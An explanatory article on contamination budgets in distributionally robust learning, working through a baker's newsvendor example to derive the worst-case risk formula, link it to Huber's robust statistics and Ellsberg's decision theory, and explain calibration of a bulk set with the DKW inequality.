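# Contamination budgets in distributionally robust learning: average performance against worst-case loss

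## Background: test data as a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases

Distributionally robust learning is a family of methods for training a model when future data may differ from the training data. A contamination budget, ε, is one way to specify how much they may differ. The designer assumes that a fraction 1−ε of future cases will come from the same source as the training data and that the remaining fraction ε may come from anywhere, then chooses the model that does best when that remainder is as harmful as possible. Raising ε protects the model against a larger share of unfamiliar cases but usually makes it somewhat worse on familiar ones.

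### Loss, average loss and distribution shift

A baker must decide each morning how many loaves to bake before knowing how many customers will want. Each unsold loaf costs 3, and each loaf short of demand costs 8. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. On ordinary days, customers want 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120 loaves in total, each equally often. These demand figures are fictitious, but the unit costs are the ones *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) uses in a version with five goods.

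The number of loaves is the baker's model, θ. In machine learning, θ would be the parameters of a classifier or a regression, which the designer also fixes in advance. The loss measures how badly one choice of θ does on one case. If the baker bakes 110 loaves and customers want 100, the loss is 30; if they want 120, it is 80. The expected loss is the mean of these losses over a distribution of cases. P is the distribution that produces the training data, and the average loss, A(θ), is the expected loss of θ under P. A(θ) is 52 for 110 loaves, 66 for 100 and 60 for 120, and no number of loaves gives a lower average loss than 110.

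The baker does not know P and has only a ledger of past days. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way to train a model, replaces the unknown expected loss with the average loss over the ledger and picks the θ that minimises this average.

This can go wrong even when the ledger contains no mistakes. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish two causes. One is overfitting, where the ledger is too short and the chosen θ fits chance features of a few weeks. The other is distribution shift, where the days on which the baker uses θ follow a distribution Q that differs from P. A shift can arise because somebody manipulates the data to make the model fail or because users apply the model in a somewhat different setting. A festival or a favourable newspaper article would be enough to cause one for the baker. A longer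 ledger cures overfitting but not distribution shift, since a thousand more ordinary days contain no information about the festival.

### A game against an opponent

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) deals with the unknown Q by way of an imaginary game. The designer first draws up an ambiguity set, 𝒬, which contains every test distribution worth guarding against, and picks θ. An opponent then looks at θ and picks the member of 𝒬 under which the expected loss is highest. The designer, who foresees this, solves

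min over θ of [ max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q loss(θ, z) ],

where z is a single test case and E_Q is the average over cases from Q. The inner maximum is the worst-case risk of θ. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the opponent's half of the problem "nature's subproblem", and nature need not be hostile for the game to be useful. If the true test distribution lies anywhere in 𝒬, the true expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case risk. That guarantee is what the designer gets in return for pessimism.

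Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) began with Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on the newsvendor problem, in which he looked for the order quantity with the best worst-case expected profit when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place DRO between two older ways of deciding under uncertainty. If 𝒬, the set of distributions under consideration, contains only one, the designer trusts it completely and minimises an ordinary expected loss. If 𝒬 contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, probabilities no longer affect the decision and only the worst outcome matters. Between these extremes, the decision depends largely on the size and shape of 𝒬. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*,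 list more recent uses in algorithmic fairness, robotics and the pretraining of language models.

As a reason to plan for the worst distribution rather than a typical one, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann point to ambiguity aversion, the widespread preference for known odds over unknown ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one whose proportions are unknown. Such findings show that the worst-case criterion resembles the way many people choose, but not that they choose well. Milder criteria also exist. Rahimian and Mehrotra describe one, due to Leonid Hurwicz, that takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases, though it typically leads to harder optimisation problems. The better argument for the worst case is that it provides a guarantee, though how good that guarantee is depends on the ambiguity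 set.

### The mixture assumption

A contamination budget gives the ambiguity set a particular form. It contains every test distribution of the form

Q = (1−ε)P + εR.

As before, P is the training distribution. R is the contaminant, a distribution the designer claims to know nothing about. Each test case comes from P with probability 1−ε and from R with probability ε, where the weight ε is between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.1, about nine mornings in ten are like those in the ledger. On the tenth, demand may be 200 loaves, or none. The opponent chooses only R, but without limits on that choice, R could include a demand of a million loaves, so a usable method has to restrict R somehow.

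In imprecise probability theory, which uses sets of distributions instead of a single distribution, the same ε has a slightly different interpretation. Chen and colleagues explain that it is the probability that the source of information is unreliable. P is then the best available account of the world, and ε is how much the designer distrusts that account.

The assumption lets R be any distribution but requires the rest of Q to follow P. The opponent can therefore make familiar cases rarer but cannot remove them. Days with a demand of 80 make up a fifth of P, so at ε = 0.1 they still make up at least 18 per cent of Q. A small budget also does not cover a small change that affects every case. If customers buy one extra loaf every day, demand becomes 81, 91, 101, 111 or 121. The change hardly matters to the baker, but the new distribution has no value in common with the old one, so only ε =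 1 would admit it. The mixture suits conditions that are mostly the same and occasionally very different. Other ambiguity sets are better suited to small changes across all cases, such as those based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move.

### The budget and the true level

The ε in the mixture above is a number that the designer chooses. It is easily confused with the true contamination level, ε*, which is the share of test cases in deployment that will come from the contaminant. The designer usually does not know ε*.

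The training data cannot supply ε* either. They come from P alone, so the same ledger is just as likely whether surges will make up none of next year's mornings or a fifth of them. Chen and colleagues state formally that ε* is not identifiable from training data without extra information about the test distribution. They therefore treat ε as a "robustness budget", much as users of Wasserstein methods treat the radius of their ambiguity sets. In their synthetic experiment, they tried a range of budgets against true levels of 0, 10 and 20 per cent of test points, but they could set those levels only because it was an experiment.

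The budget ε need not equal ε* for the guarantee to hold. A budget above ε* still covers the true Q, because R can include ordinary cases, which make up the surplus. With a budget below ε*, Q may fall outside the ambiguity set, in which case the worst-case risk is no longer guaranteed to bound the loss under Q. Increasing ε makes the guarantee more reliable but also raises the loss it allows, so a large budget is not automatically the safe choice.

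### Huber's problem

The statistician Peter Huber introduced the mixture formula in 1964, before its use in DRO, in a paper on estimating the centre of a set of measurements. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits that paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of approximate validity for a statistical model, and regards it as the founding work of its field.

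Textbook methods assumed that measurement errors follow a normal distribution. Huber supposed that this holds for only a fraction 1−ε of the observations and that the rest come from an unknown contaminating distribution. Hampel's 1973 article lists ordinary causes of contamination such as measurement blunders, misplaced decimal points, copying errors and accidentally measuring a member of another population. A single such error can ruin a sample mean. If the baker's ledger shows a demand of 100 on nine days and 1,000, written by mistake for 100, on the tenth, the mean is 190 but the median is still 100.

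In 1964, Huber looked for the estimator whose variance across large samples was smallest under the worst contaminant. He considered only symmetric contaminants, which keep the centre well defined. Least squares penalises every deviation by its square, which gives distant points a large influence. Huber's estimator does the same for small deviations, but its penalty for large ones grows only in proportion to their size. The threshold between small and large depends on the contamination fraction ε. The estimator becomes the sample mean as ε goes to 0 and the median as ε goes to 1. Huber treated ε as known and used it to set the balance between efficiency on clean data and protection against bad data.

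### Where the contamination enters

In Huber's problem, the contamination is in the data already collected, whereas a contamination budget concerns data still to come. The formula is the same, but the right response to an extreme case is reversed. An entry of 1,000 loaves in the ledger is probably a slip of the pen and should be given little weight. But the baker will bear the loss on a morning when 1,000 people really do queue outside the shop, and so should prepare for it.

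Blanchet and colleagues trace the difference between robust statistics and DRO to the order of moves. In robust statistics, the field Huber founded, the contamination happens before the decision. The statistician knows this and can try to undo it, for example by looking for the most favourable clean distribution consistent with the sample, which means minimizing over both θ and distributions. In DRO the shift happens after the decision, when it is too late to correct anything, so the designer chooses θ to minimize the maximum loss over distributions. The two fields are still closely related. Kuhn and colleagues note that replacing the worst distribution in a DRO problem with the best one recovers many of the estimators of robust statistics.

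Li and colleagues set out the whole course from clean data to deployment as a chain. With the designer's decision added, it runs:

clean distribution → training distribution → sample → choice of θ → test distribution

| Link in the chain | What can go wrong | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| From clean to training distribution | Errors and foreign cases get into the records | Huber's contamination enters here |
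| From training distribution to sample | A small sample misrepresents its source | None; the danger is overfitting |
| From sample to choice of θ | The designer trusts the sample too much, or too little | None |
| From choice of θ to test distribution | New kinds of case turn up in use | The contaminant R enters here |

In its plain form, the mixture assumption treats the clean distribution and the training distribution as the same distribution, P, so only the test data is contaminated. In practice, the training and test data can both be contaminated, which requires separate methods. Even specialists disagree about whether a given method protects against contamination in the training data or in the test data. Li and colleagues argue that one well-known "outlier-robust" form of DRO, which its inventors also offered as a remedy for corrupted training data, is a better model of the case where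 the training data is clean and the test data contains outliers.

Two similar terms with different meanings can cause confusion. Huber coined "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that withstand outliers in the observations. "Distributionally robust optimisation" became the usual name for the min-max problem only after Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye used it in 2010.

### What protection costs

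Suppose demand in the baker's town can never exceed 200 loaves a day, and a surge is a day when demand is exactly 200. Baking 120 loaves instead of 110 raises the average loss on ordinary days by 8, from 52 to 60, and lowers the loss on a surge day by 80, from 720 to 640. The ten extra loaves therefore reduce the average loss over all days only if surges make up more than one day in eleven.

A baker with a budget of ε = 0.1 will therefore bake the extra loaves. If surges make up a fifth of all days, this saves 9.6 a day on average. If no surge ever comes, the baker's daily loss is 8 higher, about 15 per cent more than necessary. The baker could not have known from the ledger which would happen.

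Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their newsvendor experiment. When they added no surges to the test data, large budgets made their method too cautious, and some rival methods did better. When they added surges, their method gave the best balance between the mean and the spread of costs. On CivilComments, a benchmark for classifying online comments, they measured accuracy over all comments and in the worst of 16 groups, defined by the identities that comments mention and the correct label. ERM classified 89.1 per cent of all comments correctly but only 2.2 per cent of those in its worst group. A method that combines a contamination budget with explicit protection for groups was 6.3 percentage points less accurate overall but classified 51.6 per cent of its worst group correctly. The budget accounts for only part of that gain, since group protection without it reached 45.6 per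 cent.

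## How the contamination fraction enters the worst-case risk

Once the opponent has picked the most harmful contaminant, the worst-case risk of a model θ is

(1−ε)A(θ) + εM(θ).

A(θ) is the average loss under the training distribution P, as before. M(θ), the worst loss, is the largest loss of θ on any case the opponent may use. In a town where demand never exceeds 200 loaves, the worst loss from baking 110 is 720, so at ε = 0.1 the worst-case risk is 0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × 720 = 118.8. For 120 loaves, the risk is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 640 = 118, which is slightly better.

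### Why the formula holds

Take a fixed θ and any one contaminant R. Under the mixture of P and R, the expected loss is

E_Q loss(θ, z) = (1−ε)A(θ) + ε E_R loss(θ, z).

The opponent controls only the last term. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so E_R loss(θ, z) is at most M(θ). The expected loss under any mixture (1−ε)P + εR is therefore at most (1−ε)A(θ) + εM(θ). The set of all such mixtures is called the forward contamination set because the contaminant adds mass to P.

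The opponent can get as close to this bound as they like. Suppose M(θ) is finite. For any η > 0, some case must have a loss above M(θ) − η, since otherwise M(θ) would be smaller. If R produces that case every time, the expected loss is above (1−ε)A(θ) + ε(M(θ) − η), which approaches the bound as η shrinks to zero. If M(θ) is infinite, R can produce cases with larger and larger losses, so the worst-case risk is infinite for every ε above zero.

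Chen and colleagues prove the formula for a contaminant that must stay inside a bulk set S, a bounded region that holds most of the training distribution. In their version, A(θ) is the average loss over the part of P inside S, and M(θ) is the largest loss in S. The proof is the same and does not require the loss to be smooth or the model to be simple. The designer only has to find one number, M(θ), instead of searching through the infinitely many distributions the opponent could choose.

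### The worst contaminant

The worst distribution puts weight 1−ε on P and the remaining ε on cases where the loss equals M(θ). If there are several such cases, any division of ε among them gives the same risk.

Which cases are worst depends on θ. If the baker makes 110 loaves, the worst contaminant is a demand of 200 on every unusual morning. If the baker makes 160, it is a demand of zero, which costs 480, while a demand of 200 costs only 320. The worst case switches from 200 to zero between 145 and 146 loaves. Because the worst distribution changes with the baker's plan even when the town stays the same, it is not a forecast of demand on unusual mornings.

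Sometimes no worst distribution exists. Suppose the baker sold dough by weight, and demand could take any value below 200 but never 200 itself. The loss from making 110 would come arbitrarily close to 720 without reaching it, and M(θ) would be 720, the supremum, which is the smallest number that no loss exceeds. Chen and colleagues show that no distribution in the set then reaches the worst-case risk. M(θ) is greater than every possible loss, so the average gap between them is positive under any R. Training is unaffected because it uses only the value of the worst-case risk, but a simulation of the worst case would have to use a contaminant that only comes close to it.

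### A straight line in ε

The formula can also be written as

A(θ) + ε(M(θ) − A(θ)).

For a fixed model, the worst-case risk is thus a straight line in ε. It goes from the average loss A(θ) at ε = 0 to the worst loss M(θ) at ε = 1, so its slope is M(θ) − A(θ). A designer who has computed A(θ) and M(θ) can calculate the worst-case risk for any budget without solving another optimisation problem.

For 110 loaves the line is 52 + 668ε, and for 120 loaves it is 60 + 580ε. Each extra percentage point of budget adds 6.68 to the first and 5.80 to the second. The lines cross at ε = 1/11, which matches the one day in eleven at which the ten extra loaves become worth baking. Each line is straight only while θ is fixed, because a designer who retrains the model for each ε also changes A(θ) and M(θ).

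Other methods have similar objectives. For example, Chen and colleagues mention trade-off robust optimisation, which mixes the average loss on the data with the worst-case risk over an ambiguity set the designer chooses. The weight in that method expresses how cautious the designer wishes to be. In the contamination formula, ε is both a weight and a share of test cases, so one can, at least in principle, compare it with the actual share.

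### A minimum probability for every event

To check from the definition whether some Q belongs to the forward contamination set, one has to find an R that makes the mixture work. Chen and colleagues give an equivalent test that does not mention R. Q belongs to the set exactly when

Q(E) ≥ (1−ε)P(E) for every event E.

Every mixture passes this test, because it keeps 1−ε of the probability that P gives to each event and R can only add to that. Conversely, suppose Q passes the test, and let T(E) = Q(E) − (1−ε)P(E). T is never negative, it adds up across disjoint events as probabilities do, and its total is 1 − (1−ε) = ε. Dividing T by ε therefore gives a probability distribution, which is the R in the definition.

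Suppose that under P, customers want 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120 loaves on 20 per cent of mornings each. Next year, under Q, they want 80 on 15 per cent of mornings and 120 on 25 per cent, and the other three shares stay the same. At ε = 0.1, every distribution in the set has a demand of 80 on at least 18 per cent of mornings, so Q is outside the set. The smallest budget that includes Q is 0.25, although only one morning in twenty has changed.

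The budget has to be this large because the test looks at proportions. The linear-vacuous distortion, a measure from imprecise probability theory, is

LV(Q, P) = the largest value of [P(E) − Q(E)] / P(E), over all events E with P(E) > 0.

LV(Q, P) is the largest fraction of its probability that any event loses in going from P to Q, which in the example is a quarter. The forward contamination set, which consists of all Q with LV(Q, P) ≤ ε, is a ball of radius ε around P, like DRO sets built from other measures of difference, except that LV is one-sided. If surges to 200 loaves never occur under P but occur on a tenth of mornings under Q, and all other probabilities shrink in proportion, LV(Q, P) is 0.1. LV(P, Q) is 1, because the surges lose all their probability in going from Q to P.

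The lower bound implies an upper one, because everything other than E must also keep at least 1−ε of its probability. E can therefore have a probability of at most (1−ε)P(E) + ε. When ε = 0.1, mornings with a demand of 80 can make up between 18 and 28 per cent of the total, and surges between 0 and 10 per cent. *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) applies these bounds to the class probabilities of a classifier with little training data. In that paper, ε may depend on the size of the training set, and so reflect a shortage of evidence rather than an expected share of strange cases.

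### Upper expectations and unreliable sources

In imprecise probability theory, the upper expectation of a quantity is its largest expected value over a set of distributions. If the quantity is a loss, its upper expectation is the worst-case risk. The name "linear-vacuous" describes the two parts of the formula. The ordinary expectation under P is linear, meaning that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The vacuous upper expectation is taken over all distributions, so it is the largest possible loss. Weighting these two parts by 1−ε and ε gives (1−ε)A(θ) + εM(θ).

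This also fits the interpretation of ε as the chance that the source of information is unreliable. With probability 1−ε, the ledger is reliable and the baker's expected loss is A(θ). With probability ε, the ledger is worthless and the baker can guarantee only that the loss will be at most M(θ).

A(θ) need not be an ordinary expectation. *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* (2016) contaminates upper expectations that already cover a whole set of distributions. The distance between the original and contaminated versions is exactly ε times the distance between the original and the vacuous one, so the dependence on ε is still linear. Chen and colleagues use the same idea in the method that combines contamination with group protection. Their opponent first chooses the worst mixture of groups, and the resulting expected loss replaces A(θ),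 while εM(θ) covers harmful cases that the groups do not describe. They identify this as discounting, which weakens a body of evidence according to how far one distrusts it, and trace it to work by Glenn Shafer and Peter Walley. *Distorting lower probabilities using common distortion models* (Nieto-Barba, Montes and Miranda, 2025) studies such extensions in general.

*Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time* (2014) treats contamination as a special case of Shafer's theory of belief functions. In this theory, one assigns weights to sets of outcomes and averages the worst outcome in each set using those weights. At ε = 0.1, the baker gives a weight of 0.18 to each of the five familiar demands and 0.1 to the set "anything from 0 to 200", which contains every demand the contaminated part leaves open. A baker who knew that unusual mornings were always quiet could replace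 that set with "anything from 0 to 110". With the same ε, the worst loss from baking 110 loaves would fall from 720 to 330, and the worst-case risk from 118.8 to 79.8.

The linear-vacuous model also has technical advantages. In *Comparison of distortion models*, Miranda, Montes and Destercke checked six types of neighbourhood around a distribution for three formal properties, and only the linear-vacuous model had all three. One property is that bounds on the probabilities of single outcomes describe the whole neighbourhood. Another is 2-monotonicity, which means that for any two events, the lowest probabilities of their union and intersection add up to at least as much as the lowest probabilities of the events themselves.

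The second property matters in robust Bayesian statistics, where P is a prior belief and contamination expresses doubt about it. In *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities*, Wasserman and Kadane (1990) derive an upper bound on the posterior probability of an event when the prior may be any member of a set. For sets that meet two regularity conditions, they prove that the bound is exact if and only if the upper prior probabilities satisfy the reversed 2-monotonicity inequality. Chen and colleagues cite the same paper for the upper and lower bounds of a contamination set.

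One need not choose the model with the lowest upper expectation. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) calls that rule Γ-maximin when it is stated for gains instead of losses, and notes that it reduces to judging each decision by its worst outcome when one knows nothing. An alternative is E-admissibility, which keeps every decision that is best under at least one distribution in the set. At ε = 0.1, it would let the baker make any number of loaves from 110 to 120, whereas the worst-case rule picks 120.

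### Ellsberg's rule and maxmin expected utility

Decision theorists arrived at a similar formula by asking how people choose when they do not trust their own probabilities. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, observed that many people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than they really think it is. He proposed that they rank each action by

ρ × (expected payoff under the best estimate) + (1−ρ) × (lowest reasonable expected payoff),

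where ρ is their confidence in the best estimate. With losses in place of payoffs, 1−ρ does the work of ε. Ellsberg credited much of the argument to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann.

His example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A winning bet is worth 6 and a losing one is worth 0. The best estimate is that the three colours are equally common, and ρ is 1/4. The last column of the table differs only in allowing the worst case to be any urn, including one without red balls.

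| Bet | Best estimate | Lowest reasonable expectation | Ellsberg's index | Index if any urn were possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Ellsberg's index ranks red above black, and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow". Most people he asked had these preferences, but no single set of probabilities can produce them. The first preference requires red to be more likely than black, while the second requires black to be more likely than red, since yellow counts equally in both options.

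The preferences disappear in the last column. Every bet can lose, so the worst case is 0 for all of them, and they differ only under the best estimate. Ellsberg thought complete ignorance too rare to build a rule on, and he took the minimum only over distributions that the person still considers reasonable, so the contaminant in his rule is not arbitrary.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* also considers the obvious objection from a defender of ordinary expected utility, that the best estimate already includes the bad possibilities at their proper weight, so the rule counts them twice. Ellsberg's cautious decision maker replies that the estimate rests on very little information, and that the rule leads to actions whose expected value does not depend much on which reasonable distribution is correct. This reply is strongest when the estimate is poor and the stakes are high. Ellsberg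 admitted that the rule also tends to favour familiar courses of action over new ones, and he declined to say whether people who follow it are rational.

Almost three decades later, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which preferences fit a worst-case rule. They kept the usual requirements, such as consistent rankings, but made two changes. If someone prefers one option to another, mixing each with the same certain payoff must not reverse that preference, but mixing each with the same uncertain option may. If someone is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's urn, tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow gives an expected payoff of 2 whatever the urn contains, while a bet on black alone could have an expected payoff of 0.

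Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. Loss is negative utility, so this is the DRO criterion. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) makes this link explicit and describes a later generalisation that gives every distribution a penalty instead of either including it in the set or excluding it.

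The forward contamination set is one set of this kind, and Ellsberg's rule corresponds to another, in which R ranges over only the reasonable distributions. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either set and does not determine ε. Its set of distributions summarises one person's preferences, so it could describe a baker's preferences perfectly even if the baker is badly wrong about surges.

### Why ε cannot rank classifiers by their errors

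The bets in the last column of the table all had the same worst case. The same thing happens to classifiers when the loss simply counts mistakes. This is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose the opponent may choose inputs and labels freely. For any classifier, they can take any input, see which answer it gives, and attach a different label. M(θ) is therefore 1 for every classifier, and the worst-case risk is

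(1−ε) × error rate + ε.

At ε = 0.1, a classifier that is wrong on 8 per cent of ordinary cases has a worst-case risk of 17.2 per cent, and one that is wrong on 12 per cent has a worst-case risk of 20.8 per cent. The classifier with the lower risk under P also has the lower worst-case risk at every ε below 1, and at ε = 1 all classifiers tie.

Even if the opponent must use correct labels, M(θ) is still 1 for any classifier that makes a mistake on at least one input the opponent may use. Random answers lower M(θ) if the opponent cannot foresee them. In a two-class task, a coin toss has a worst-case risk of 50 per cent whatever ε is. Once ε exceeds about 0.46, that is lower than the worst-case risk of the classifier with 8 per cent error, so minimising worst-case risk would favour the coin toss, which few designers would want.

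Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, reach a related result for ambiguity sets based on f-divergences, which measure how unevenly an opponent has reweighted the training distribution. The opponent may make existing cases more or less common, up to a limit δ, but cannot introduce new ones. Under the 0–1 loss, cases differ only in whether the classifier gets them right, so the opponent moves weight from correctly classified cases to misclassified ones. The resulting increase in risk depends only on the original error rate. As long as the worst-case risk stays below 1, ranking classifiers by worst-case risk gives the same order as ranking them by risk under P.

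With the Pearson divergence, which averages the squared change in the weights, and δ = 0.5, the two classifiers above would have worst-case risks of 27.2 and 35.0 per cent. The gap between them grows from 4 percentage points to 7.8, whereas contamination at ε = 0.1 shrinks it to 3.6. The order of the classifiers stays the same in both cases.

In practice, designers train with a smoother substitute for the 0–1 loss, such as cross-entropy, which also penalises confident errors. Hu and colleagues show that this does not remove the difficulty for f-divergence sets. For a common family of substitute losses, if the designer knows P exactly and can choose any classifier, one solution of the worst-case problem gives the same predictions as the best classifier for P. With finite data and a limited class of models, a solution of the worst-case problem is also a solution, or at least a stationary point,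 of ordinary ERM with a steeper loss, which gives more influence to cases with large losses, including outliers.

Hu and colleagues blame both the 0–1 loss and the opponent's freedom to reweight each case separately. They propose sorting the training data into groups and letting the opponent change only the groups' proportions. They tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, assuming shifts in class proportions. On ordinary test data, the unstructured method made more errors than ERM on all eight datasets, and the grouped method made more on seven. Under the worst change in class proportions, the grouped method did better than ERM on seven. The evaluation favoured the grouped method because it used the same kind of shift as the training. Still, the results show that restricting the opponent can change which classifier is best.

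With contamination budgets, ε affects training only through the substitute loss. The largest cross-entropy over a bulk set, M(θ), differs between classifiers, so the term εM(θ) can change which θ training selects. But if the new θ has a higher error rate under P, its worst-case risk under the 0–1 loss is also higher at every budget below 1. It can then improve only on some other measure, such as the worst-group accuracy that Chen and colleagues report for CivilComments.

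## Keeping the worst case finite and computable

If the baker moves to a city where demand has no upper limit, M(θ) is infinite whether the baker makes 110 loaves, 120 or 120,000. Every plan then has infinite worst-case risk at any contamination budget above zero, so minimising that risk cannot distinguish a sensible plan from an absurd one.

### How a tiny budget can ruin a model

Linear regression with absolute loss fails in the same way. The model predicts a number y, such as a house price, from a list of features x using the formula w·x + b, where w contains one weight for each feature. Its loss is |y − w·x − b|. If y has no limit, the opponent can make the loss arbitrarily large by choosing a y far enough from the prediction.

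Logistic loss, a common choice for classifiers with two classes, fails differently. If the label y is either 1 or −1, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))).

The logistic loss is close to zero when w·x + b is large and has the same sign as y. When the sign is wrong, the loss grows roughly in proportion to |w·x + b|. If the features are unbounded and any of them has a non-zero weight, the opponent can make |w·x + b| arbitrarily large and attach the wrong label, so the worst-case loss is infinite. If all the feature weights are zero, x has no effect and the loss cannot exceed log(1 + exp(|b|)). Only these models have a finite worst-case risk, so training to minimize that risk produces a classifier that gives the same prediction for every input.

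This happens at ε = 0.0001 just as it does at ε = 0.5. Suppose the two classes are equally common and ERM finds a classifier with an average loss of 0.05. Raising ε from 0 to 0.0001, to protect against one case in 10,000, replaces that classifier with one that ignores the input and always gives each class a probability of one half. The average loss rises to log 2, or about 0.69.

A simulation can hide the problem. A designer might draw many demands at random and replace M(θ) with the largest loss among them, which is always finite. For the baker's costs of 3 and 8, the lowest worst loss that any plan can achieve is

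(3 × 8)/(3 + 8) × (highest demand drawn − lowest demand drawn).

With demands from 0 to 200, this is about 436. Chen and colleagues derive the formula and point out that if demand is unbounded, the highest demand drawn keeps rising as the designer draws more. The baker's plan would then depend on how many demands the designer drew.

Capping the loss does not help much either. If the baker's loss is capped at 1,000 per morning, then M(θ) is 1,000 for every number of loaves, because some level of demand always produces a loss that reaches the cap. As with the 0–1 loss, ε then does not affect which plan is best. A useful remedy has to limit which cases the contaminant can contain.

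### Assuming a limit

The simplest way to keep the worst case finite is to assume that all possible cases lie in a bounded region. Sometimes the designer knows this is true, as when a form accepts only ages from 0 to 120. Kuhn and colleagues note that early work on ambiguity sets built from measures of difference assumed a finite list of possible outcomes, which also keeps the largest loss finite.

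Without such knowledge, the designer has to guess. Chen and colleagues examine two rules that Jiang and Guan proposed in 2018. One allows each variable to deviate from its mean by up to three standard deviations, which can exclude all the data. This would happen in a chain of 16 bakeries where, each day, one bakery chosen at random sells 100 loaves more or fewer than usual and the others sell exactly the usual number. Each bakery's demand has a standard deviation of 25, so the rule allows deviations of up to 75. Every day on record falls outside the allowed region because one bakery's demand deviates by 100.

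The other rule uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its mean, to find an ellipsoid guaranteed to contain a given share of the data. The rule needs a finite variance, so it guarantees nothing for heavy-tailed distributions that lack one.

Kernel methods instead restrict the losses to a class of functions, each with a norm that measures its size and roughness. If the loss belongs to the class, its worst-case risk is at most its average plus a penalty proportional to its norm. But with the usual bounded kernels, every function in the class is bounded, so this guarantee does not cover absolute loss on unbounded data. Chen and colleagues also show that the kernel ambiguity set contains every contamination of P once its radius is large enough, so the true worst-case risk of such a loss is still infinite even when the designer minimises a finite objective.

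### Learning the bulk set from data

Chen and colleagues confine the contaminant to a bulk set S, which they estimate from the training data. S should satisfy P(S) ≥ 1−γ with probability at least 1−δ, where γ is the largest share of ordinary cases the designer will leave outside S, and δ is the largest acceptable risk that an unlucky sample produces a set that leaves out more.

The designer first splits the sample at random into a fitting part and a held-out part of m cases. The fitting part is used to define a score s(z), which measures how far a case is from the centre of the data. For the baker, this could be the distance from mean demand in standard deviations. With several variables, the score can be the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations between them. The cases with a score of at most t then form an ellipsoid. Scoring each case by its largest standardised deviation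 in any variable gives a box instead. Raising t makes either region larger without changing its shape.

The held-out part determines t. Let F(t) be the probability under P that a case scores at most t, and let F_m(t) be the share of held-out cases that do. According to the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, with probability at least 1−δ these two differ by no more than

r = √(log(2/δ)/(2m))

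at every t at once. The designer picks the smallest t for which F_m(t) − r ≥ 1−γ. Whenever the DKW bound holds, F(t) is then at least 1−γ as well, and F(t) is the probability of S.

The bound must hold at every t because the designer chooses t after seeing the scores. The split matters because a score tends to fit the cases that produced it better than new ones, so reusing those cases to choose t would make S too small. Conformal prediction, a related technique, also sets a threshold from held-out scores, but it guarantees only that a new case falls inside with the stated probability on average over possible samples. The DKW procedure gives a guarantee about the particular S the designer obtains.

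With 1,000 held-out cases and γ = δ = 0.05, r is 0.043 and t is the 993rd smallest score. The target allows 5 per cent of P to lie outside S, which corresponds to 50 held-out cases, but S leaves out only seven. The other 43 are a margin for sampling error.

### How many held-out cases are enough

F_m(t) cannot exceed 1, so a suitable t exists only if γ ≥ r. Solving this for m gives m ≥ log(2/δ)/(2γ²), and the smallest whole numbers that satisfy it are:

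| Share of P allowed outside S (γ) | Held-out cases, δ = 0.05 | Held-out cases, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 265 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |

Halving γ quadruples the number of records required, while reducing δ increases it much less. For γ = δ = 0.05, the baker would need about two years of daily records, in addition to the days used to fit the score. Chen and colleagues list this data requirement as a limitation of their method and call for calibration methods that use data more efficiently.

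The DKW inequality requires 738 held-out cases largely because it covers every threshold the designer might have picked. With 738 cases, the chosen t is the largest score. A designer who decided in advance to use the largest score would need only 59 cases, because the chance that 59 independent scores all fall below the level that covers 95 per cent of P is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent.

However, a threshold set by one extreme case is fragile. With 1,000 held-out cases in their newsvendor experiment, Chen and colleagues could certify γ down to 0.043. At that value, t was the largest score and the results became unstable for large ε. Raising γ to 0.05 removed the instability. At γ = 0.10 and above, S was so small that its worst loss was less informative. For about a thousand held-out cases, they recommend setting γ slightly above the minimum, so that about ten scores lie outside S. For more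 than 100,000, they suggest a γ between 0.01 and 0.05, because a smaller one would make the model guard against extremely rare cases.

The designer can also build S from separate blocks of variables. In their regression on house prices, Chen and colleagues use an ellipsoid for the features and an interval for the price, so the region does not assume that features and prices will keep the relationship they had in the training data. The designer must then divide γ and δ between the blocks. If γ = 0.10 and δ = 0.05 overall, an equal split gives each block 0.05 and 0.025, and the minimum held-out sample rises from 185 to 877.

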